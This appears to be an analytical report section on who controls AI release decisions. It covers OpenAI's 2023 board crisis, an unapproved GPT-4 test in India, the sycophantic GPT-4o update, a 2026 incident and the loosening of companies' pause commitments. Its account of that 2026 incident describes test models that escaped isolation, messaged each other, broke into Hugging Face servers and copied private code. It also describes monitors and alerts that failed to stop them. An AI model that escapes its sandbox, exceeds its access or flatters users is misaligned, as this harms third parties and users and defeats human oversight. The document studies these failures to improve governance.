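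Some investors may have opposed the audit committee proposal because they thought it unnecessary. Alphabet's board argued that it already had technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. This committee can investigate any matter it chooses, with access to all of Alphabet's records and employees. But it met only once in 2025, and its three members also make up the audit committee. Alphabet says the committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risk, but doesn't explicitly mention AI or a power to halt a release.

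The vote is a reason not to treat shareholders as representatives of the public. Giving Alphabet's investors equal votes would make the founders more accountable, but mainly to people who want the company to make money. Microsoft's stockholders can already replace its board, and they have the same interest.

### Two attempts at independence inside Google

Google has twice come close to giving people outside its management a formal role in decisions about AI. In March 2019, it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outside experts to advise it on questions such as facial recognition. Employees and others objected to some of the members, particularly the president of a conservative think tank. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

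The council could have recommended against a product but had no power to block it. Its members might have embarrassed Google by resigning or speaking publicly, though executives would still have made the decision.

The more ambitious attempt was by DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for greater legal independence. Its leaders had proposed a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind remained part of the company.

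The proposed terms are unclear from public accounts. If DeepMind had become a separate legal entity with its own board, it might have been able to withhold a dangerous model from Google or set conditions on its use. As a division of Google, DeepMind can object to instructions, but its leaders work for the people who give them. Its independence would still have been limited, because it relied on Google for money and computing power. DeepMind's leaders would have gained most of the power, and the public had not chosen them either.

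### What would make an ethics board effective?

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier define an ethics board as a group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They identify five choices a company must make when it creates one: the board's responsibilities, legal form, members and resources, and whether its decisions are binding.

An internal committee's responsibilities can range from interpreting the company's principles to reviewing individual releases. Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leaders on AI. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee had a more specific role. It oversaw the laboratory's human rights policy and helped decide how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A committee that reviews particular models is more likely to affect a disputed launch than one that gives general advice.

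An oversight board's legal form affects how easily executives can control or abolish it. Microsoft's Aether committee and DeepMind's committee were internal bodies. A company can make a board harder to abolish by creating a separate legal entity and signing a contract with it. Meta did this with its Oversight Board, whose binding decisions cover content on Facebook and Instagram but not the release of AI models. Google's 2019 council had outside members but apparently no such legal protection.

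The 2019 council collapsed because of its membership. An ethics board needs people who understand the technology and members whom employees and the public will accept, and Google announced the names before securing that acceptance. Insiders avoid some of this controversy and know more about the models, but their careers depend on the executives whose plans they review.

Whether a board's decisions are binding matters most when it disagrees with executives. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for its police technology. In 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. An advisory board can publicise a disagreement through mass resignation only once, because few members remain to give advice.

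A binding decision is worth little if the board lacks the time and staff to make it well. Schuett and colleagues warn that part-time members may be unable to examine a company's risk management properly. They add that a weak board could make matters worse, because other teams might check less if they assumed the board would catch mistakes.

Meta's framework provides for a team of reviewers from several disciplines "as needed", and xAI's does not mention a council. None of the four companies' current frameworks gives an ethics board the power to stop a release. Executives can therefore reject such advice, much as OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's, but they have no committee like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee above them.

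### Is it better to have one person in charge?

Ordinary company control has the advantage that everyone can know whom to blame. If a model from Meta disabled a hospital's computers, the public could reasonably hold Zuckerberg responsible. After a similar failure at OpenAI, the chief executive, the SSC and two overlapping boards could each blame someone else. An elaborate structure can also fail to hold when someone uses it, as when OpenAI's board fired Altman and he quickly returned.

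A founder with secure control is also freer to be cautious. Zuckerberg could hold back a profitable model for a year and angry investors could not remove him, whereas Microsoft's executives might lose their jobs for doing the same.

But the same security protects a founder who releases the model too early. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which outside reviewers grade companies' safety practices, suggests that much depends on the person in charge. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Both companies have a founder with majority control, so founder control alone doesn't explain either result.

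Accountability in Bovens' sense also requires more than knowing who is responsible. Meta's Chief AI Officer has to answer to Zuckerberg, but nobody inside Meta can reliably hold Zuckerberg to account. The argument that responsibility is clear is weaker still for Google and xAI, which do not publicly identify the person or body that approves a release.

Microsoft fits the argument best. The company says which group of executives decides, its board can dismiss them, and stockholders can replace the board. This gives the executives a reason to avoid a disaster that would damage the company, but less reason to avoid harm that falls mostly on strangers, unless lawsuits, regulators or lost customers make the company pay for it.

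A company could keep one clear decision-maker and still let someone else block a launch. Meta, for example, could leave approval with the Chief AI Officer but give the Director of Alignment and Risk a veto and protection from dismissal. The public would know whom to hold responsible for a launch, and testers could appeal to someone with the power to stop it. But Zuckerberg could later abolish the veto unless Meta had made a binding commitment to an outsider. OpenAI made such a commitment when two attorneys general had legal power over its nonprofit, but Meta has no nonprofit parent to give them similar leverage.

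## What happened when internal checks were put to the test?

A rule that lets a board or a safety specialist block a launch gives them formal authority, the legal right to decide. Real authority is the power to make a decision hold when others resist it. Four cases between 2022 and 2026 suggest how much the two can differ. All four involve OpenAI's models, largely because a lawsuit, former employees and the company's own reports have revealed more about OpenAI than about its competitors.

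### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board with no duty to make money for investors controlled OpenAI. Microsoft had put $13 billion into the company but had no seat on the board. On November 17, four directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, a decision that did not require the approval of investors or employees. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors who held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

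OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, Fortune (2024) reports. According to Good Morning America, Microsoft then announced it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI department. In a letter, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees called on the directors to resign and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had promised them all jobs. TIME adds that venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return, and that OpenAI's staff held valuable equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion. The staff stood to lose much of their equity's value if the company fell apart.

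The directors could not even rely on the people they chose to replace Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, worked for Altman's return during her two days as interim chief executive. Her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

On November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, had by then signed the employees' letter. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

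The dismissal still had some effect. Altman came back without a board seat, and a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings and returned Altman to the board.

WilmerHale found that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion", although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They had also acted hurriedly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The process was poor by Daniels and Sabin's conditions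 for fairness, because the directors published almost none of their grounds and gave nobody a chance to persuade them otherwise.

OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check the summary against it. Testimony in *Musk v. Altman* has since supplied some of the missing details. McCauley told the court in 2026 that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She described lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

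Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge (2026). Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Murati complained that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

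Some of these witnesses have reasons to criticise Altman. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies, and Musk, who brought the case, owns another. But the witnesses agree on the main complaint, and their accounts are consistent with WilmerHale's finding that no dangerous product prompted the dismissal. The directors were worried more generally that they could not be confident the chief executive would tell them if OpenAI did build something dangerous.

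### Did profit defeat the board, or did it defeat itself?

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, drew a pessimistic conclusion within weeks. According to Board Agenda's summary of his Harvard Business Review article, he argues that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives. OpenAI had done this on paper by giving investors no votes, but it still needed their money, as well as employees whose wealth depended on the company's value.

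Tallarita borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to describe how companies founded for another purpose gradually come to put profit first. He writes that nobody has yet designed a company that reliably prevents it. Making directors independent of investors is not enough, because it removes a reason to pursue profit without giving them a reason to pursue the mission. Directors might also need outside scrutiny and rewards tied to the social goal.

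He sees more hope in making safety profitable, so that investors' interests align with the mission. Even then, he considers corporate governance a temporary measure, because it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug" if an AI system became uncontrollable. He thinks only governments can manage a risk of that size.

The competing explanation is that the directors lost because they did not explain themselves. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about its reasons. If the directors had published two or three clear examples of Altman's conduct, or let him respond to them first, the staff might have split. Instead, hundreds of employees had to choose between Altman, whom they knew, and four directors who would not say what he had done.

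The board had some grounds for acting without warning. McCauley testified that after the dismissal the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". With a week's notice, Altman could have made those calls before the vote. But that risk justifies secrecy only until the decision is public, and the board still withheld its reasons afterwards.

The best evidence that a fuller explanation would not have been enough is that Sutskever and Murati, who already knew much of what the board knew, both ended up supporting Altman's return. Murati said she did so because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". But that risk came mainly from hundreds of employees who were threatening to leave and knew far less than she did. Microsoft's offer of jobs made their threat credible, and the board's silence gave them little reason not to make it.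 Profit pressure and poor explanation therefore both seem to have mattered, and it isn't clear that either alone would have been enough to bring Altman back.

The case is weaker evidence of what would happen in a safety dispute. No board has publicly tried to stop a particular dangerous model, explained why, and then faced a revolt. Employees might be more willing to accept a month's delay than the loss of a popular chief executive, especially if their own safety team had asked for the delay.

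Anthropic's investors and customers immediately asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it could not. According to TIME, one of his reasons was that even the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust owe duties to stockholders. This reassured investors, but it also left those directors less free to defy them.

Toner and McCauley came to agree with Tallarita that AI companies need outside oversight. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-regulation would be unenforceable without it, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

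### A test in India that the safety board had not approved

The directors' doubts about what they were hearing followed a specific incident. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that neither company had yet released. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch story, describes the test as one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman.

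The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such models. According to Microsoft's description of its safety policies, the companies set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products. Microsoft cites GPT-4 as a model that went through this review.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, gave a different account to the New York Times in June 2024, in an article that the NZ Herald republished. He said he had been told that Microsoft began the Indian test without the safety board's approval. In his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor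 of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

After the New Yorker investigated the episode in 2026, Microsoft contradicted Shaw's denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. This establishes which model Microsoft used, but not whether anyone had approved the test. The claim that nobody had approved it comes from Kokotajlo's second-hand account and the New Yorker's sources, who also said that OpenAI had advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft could perhaps have argued that a limited trial was not a "first release", but it initially denied the facts.

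OpenAI's directors were in a weak position to object to a test they had not heard about. Madhyamam reports that Altman did not mention it at a board meeting and that McCauley heard about it informally afterwards. It is unclear how much Altman knew at the meeting, since the same account says that OpenAI's leadership had not been told at the time.

People who used Bing in India had even less say. They did not know they were testing an unreleased model because, as Semafor pointed out, Microsoft did not at first disclose the trial. The two companies are American, and their safety board was not accountable to anyone in India.

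The safety board was weak because it depended on somebody bringing it a model. Microsoft had its own access to GPT-4 and its own product to launch, so it could go ahead without asking. OpenAI had little more success with persuasion, and Microsoft launched despite its warning. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI urged Microsoft to take its time with the public version, because it would be hard to reduce the chatbot's false and strange answers.

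The same weakness appeared inside OpenAI. Murati testified that Altman was not truthful with her about whether a later model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Musk's lawyers asked their hired expert David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right whether or not Altman did this, because executives who can skip a review when they expect a good result will also skip it when their expectation is wrong.

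Nobody has reported any penalty for Microsoft. The test in India seems to have mattered mainly because it added to the directors' distrust of Altman a year later.

### An update that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI has described one case in which it went ahead with a launch despite its own testers' doubts. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It could also endorse their doubts, feed their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

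Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who received the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it, said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their complaints were mostly about tone and style, and none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI also didn't test for sycophancy when deciding whether to launch a model.

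OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update that users liked because a few specialists had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The Preparedness Framework did not help, because its thresholds cover severe harms and flattery is far less serious. OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision. Nothing in its account suggests that the testers had a veto, that any of them formally asked for a delay, or that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) took part.

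Dismissing the testers' concerns was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. Specialists often dislike something about a new version, and a company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. But it was foreseeable that the A/B tests would miss excessive flattery, because they measured what users liked, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI also suspected that the problem came partly from a training change that rewarded the model for answers users gave a thumbs-up.

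This case complicates the debate over whether experts or the public should control such decisions. The company gave users' reactions more weight than the expert testers' doubts, and the result was worse. But an A/B test is a poor model of public control, because each user reacted to only a few answers, without knowing about the experiment or hearing the testers' objections. If the same people had discussed whether a chatbot should encourage an angry user, they might well have sided with the testers.

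OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By the Sunday after the launch, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good. Few companies have explained a bad release decision so openly. But the explanation came after users' complaints had made the problem obvious, and the withdrawal came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

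### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face incident?

The July 2026 incident began with a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the test. The models escaped their isolated environments, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into other organisations' systems to look for answers to the test. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

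Several people at OpenAI had a chance to intervene earlier. In late May, one team noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the tests. They advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in Not For Private Gain.

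On July 4, the models' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation, fixed the weaknesses it found, and resumed the tests on July 7. The models were back on the internet within about a day, and they reached Hugging Face that weekend.

No executive or board is known to have overruled anyone in these weeks. The staff handling the alert and the outage seem to have made the decisions not to stop and then to resume. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the messages between models or understand what they meant. People outside the team with the most important information had to decide whether to continue.

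The June advice had some justification. The models' task was to attack software, so some alarming activity was normal, and stopping would have wasted time and computing power. But unauthorised communication and internet access were not part of the test. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Under the 30-minute rule it adopted in August, staff would have had to stop the tests, because they could not have shown that a true alert was false.

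OpenAI also had software that could have warned it, which checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but did not run it on these tests. The company told reporters in August that it had monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Someone had therefore put these tests in a lower risk category, even though they measured hacking ability and ran with reduced safeguards.

How staff classified the problem also affected who dealt with it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security matter, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team naturally looks for a vulnerability to fix, while alignment specialists might have asked whether it was wise to restart the same models at all.

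Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 but could not say whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, and staff began to stop the tests. They linked the tests to the attack the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. OpenAI disclosed this promptly once it knew, but by then Hugging Face had spent several days dealing with an attacker it could not identify.

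The full explanation took another five weeks. Meanwhile, executives at other AI companies demanded more detail, and Brockman declined to answer journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day, so the public did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI.

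OpenAI says the SSC oversaw the review. It is still unknown whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had a say in resuming the tests. The committee's known interventions all concerned releases.

That gap affects how much the public should trust the committee's oversight of the review. If the SSC knew about the warnings in June, it was partly overseeing a review of its own response. If it did not, the review should have examined why the company's main safety body had not been told. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the dates when it briefed the committee.

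Hugging Face could not object beforehand because it did not know the tests were taking place. Its position was much like that of the hospital patient in the disputed launch, except that the harm came from a model nobody had decided to launch. Public authorities became involved only afterwards. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and officials in other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

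### Two pauses in training

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

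OpenAI gave two reasons. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was its finding on August 7 that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. If it did, the Preparedness Framework would require OpenAI to halt development. Company representatives told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

If Astra was the main reason, the pause is fairly good evidence that a written commitment can restrain a company even when obeying it is expensive. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" and estimated that the additional monitoring would increase the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. But Hugging Face had already made it hard to carry on as before. With customers, safety researchers and state officials watching, OpenAI might have paused without any framework, and the public evidence does not show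 which was the main reason.

The pause was also short. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, two days after publishing the technical report. A short pause can be enough if the safeguards are ready, but it was up to OpenAI to judge whether they were, and the company has not said whether the SSC had to agree.

Less than a month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In June, staff had learned of a similar breach and let the tests continue. The September pause is therefore the clearest sign that OpenAI's behaviour had changed as well as its rules. The company lost eleven days of work on its most valuable models, and it apparently paused without another organisation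 first reporting an attack.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries should build tools for coordinating this kind of "pacing". He had a commercial reason to want that, since a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. His argument is also sound on safety grounds, because OpenAI's executives will find a pause harder to approve if the company lost customers during the last one.

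### Whose decisions held?

| | Who had formal authority? | Whose decision held? | What changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's removal, 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Employees and Microsoft, who wanted him back | The threat of mass departures |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | The joint Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft | Nothing that is publicly known |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Whoever approved the launch, until users complained | Users' complaints |
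| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | OpenAI's executives and, arguably, the SSC | Staff handling the alert and the outage | A later alert, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |

People who could act without asking anyone tended to have the real authority. Microsoft could start a test, employees could resign, and the staff on call could let a run continue. Bodies with formal authority mostly had to learn of a problem first and then get others to cooperate. OpenAI's board made a decision in 2023, but it could not run the company without the people who opposed that decision.

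Stopping also usually took more effort than continuing. In the GPT-4o case, testers' vague worries had to outweigh good test results, and in June 2026 the tests continued because nobody saw enough reason to end them. OpenAI's August rule reverses this for some kinds of alert. It may do more for safety than another committee would, because it doesn't depend on a part-time director hearing about the problem in time.

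Formal authority still had some effect. The 2023 board used its legal power to force an investigation and keep Altman off the board for several months. Executives also appear to have accepted the SSC's two delays, which didn't threaten anyone's job or the company's survival.

These cases are a poor sample of override decisions. The public knows about the Indian test because former employees talked, about GPT-4o because users noticed, about Hugging Face because the victim reported an attack, and about much of the board's reasoning because Musk sued. When a check works, usually nothing happens and nobody outside the company hears about it, so the record probably makes internal checks look worse than they are. It also omits any bad decisions that did no visible harm.

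Employees who spoke out could also lose money. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing their equity. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it dropped the clause after journalists exposed it. Other people who knew about similar disputes may have signed and kept quiet. The SSC's requests for a delay became public only because its chair, Zico Kolter, had to testify at a trial, and no comparable trial has yet made records from Anthropic, Google or Meta public.

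## Can a company set aside its own published commitments?

A company can usually set aside its own published commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their main safety policies themselves, and either can replace its policy without outside permission. A written promise can still affect a company's behaviour while it remains in force, as it may have when OpenAI paused some training in August 2026. How hard a promise is to withdraw depends mainly on where the company made it.

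### What holds a company to its word

A company is not bound by a goal that it states but does not promise to meet. If it breaks a voluntary policy, staff, customers and officials may trust it less. A contract gives the other party a right to enforce the promise. A rule in the certificate of incorporation binds the directors until the company formally amends it, and a statute lets a public authority penalize violations.

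| What binds the company | Commitment | How the company could get out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anthropic's safety recommendations for the whole industry | It has no need to, because it never promised to follow them alone |
| Reputation | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Sam Altman's 2026 principles | Publish a new version |
| Contract | The approval right of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and OpenAI's agreement with California to publish its Charter | Persuade the other party to change the terms |
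| Certificate of incorporation | The rule that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission on safety | Amend the certificate, probably with the OpenAI Foundation's written approval |
| Statute | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Revise the framework and publish the reasons |

OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, but it wrote the framework and can rewrite it, so the statute is less restrictive than its place in the table suggests.

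### The promise to stop and help a rival

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI worried that the last stage of the race to build AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

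The company later used this promise to reassure the public. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it alongside the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

It is hard to say when OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another developer and help it instead would apply. Suppose a competitor announces that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether the estimate is right, whether the competitor shares OpenAI's values, and whether it takes safety seriously. OpenAI would also have to accept that it is behind. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and a company that expects to win has no reason to think the promise applies. The competitor would also have to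 accept the help, and an agreement between two leading companies to stop competing might raise antitrust problems.

The Charter does not name anyone to make these judgements. By default, the chief executive and the board would make them, and would be deciding whether to give up the company's main business. If this counts as a safety decision, the directors cannot consider stockholders' losses, and the SSC could claim a right of approval. If it counts as business strategy, the directors can weigh those losses against the mission. The promise appears under the Charter's heading "Long-term safety", which supports treating it as a safety decision.

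The restructuring agreements strengthened the promise somewhat by requiring the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website, with the promise intact. California's attorney general could therefore object if OpenAI deleted it. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise by continuing to compete, because the trigger is only an example of what "might" count.

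OpenAI has also published newer principles that omit the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Such cooperation may be more realistic than helping a rival win, and it includes governments. But the statement is a prediction and does not commit OpenAI to stop.

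Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This goes too far, because the company has not withdrawn the Charter. But the confusion is OpenAI's fault, because Altman promised in the new principles to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change" and did not explain how they relate to the Charter's promise to step aside.

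### When must each company stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published safety frameworks in 2023 that required them to stop under some conditions. The companies have since revised these frameworks in different ways.

| | When must the company stop? | Does a rival's conduct loosen the rule? | Who approves a change to the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | When a model's risk remains Critical after safeguards | No | Company leaders, whom the board can reverse |
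| OpenAI, April 2025 | When a model reaches Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Yes, under published conditions | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and with SSC oversight |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | When a model crosses a threshold and the required safeguards are not ready | Possibly | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | When a model could automate AI research, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or every close competitor has strong safeguards | Yes, because one careless competitor can remove the duty to delay | The board, after consulting the LTBT |

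OpenAI's 2025 revision added a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

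OpenAI's 2025 rule on Critical models is formally still in force. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company has promised to rewrite the framework because it no longer suits the systems being built. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the new version will keep the duty to stop.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

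In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The policy allowed the company to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as one involving a reckless rogue state, and only after consulting governments.

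The exception grew in later versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. But a footnote allows Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another developer crosses a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

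In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the general promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains two narrower promises to delay. Both cover only models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two cases. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

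Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it made explicit in April 2026 after readers found the February wording unclear. But companies have always been free to pause, and the earlier promise was meant to require it.

If the disputed launch took place at Anthropic, the testers would get little help from the policy. It sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for automated research. None specifically concerns breaking into computer systems, so the officers in charge could launch on the original date without breaking a promise to delay.

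But the head of product's argument about the competitor could bring in other decision-makers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it considers them acceptable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the LTBT must also approve the report.

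This gives the trust a power it lacks over ordinary releases, and that power covers the excuse most open to abuse. But Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, so the trustees' approval might not come before a particular launch. In ordinary cases, the officers share their decision with the board and trust only after approving the report, whereas the 2025 policy required them to share it before going ahead.

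### Was the change justified?

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

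The argument has some force, because a month's pause by one developer protects few people if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next day. But Anthropic makes money by continuing, and it is judging for itself that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. The argument also leaves out the pressure a pause could put on others. If a leading company stopped work at great cost and explained why, governments would find the danger harder to ignore.

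Many critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression.

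A commenter on the same post replied that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. He also writes that people had relied on these promises when making important decisions.

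Karnofsky is right about the text, but this does not fully answer the critics. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because employees said it would pause has a reasonable complaint, even if a footnote allowed the company to change its mind. Customers and legislators who gave Anthropic credit for accepting a burdensome restriction could make the same complaint.

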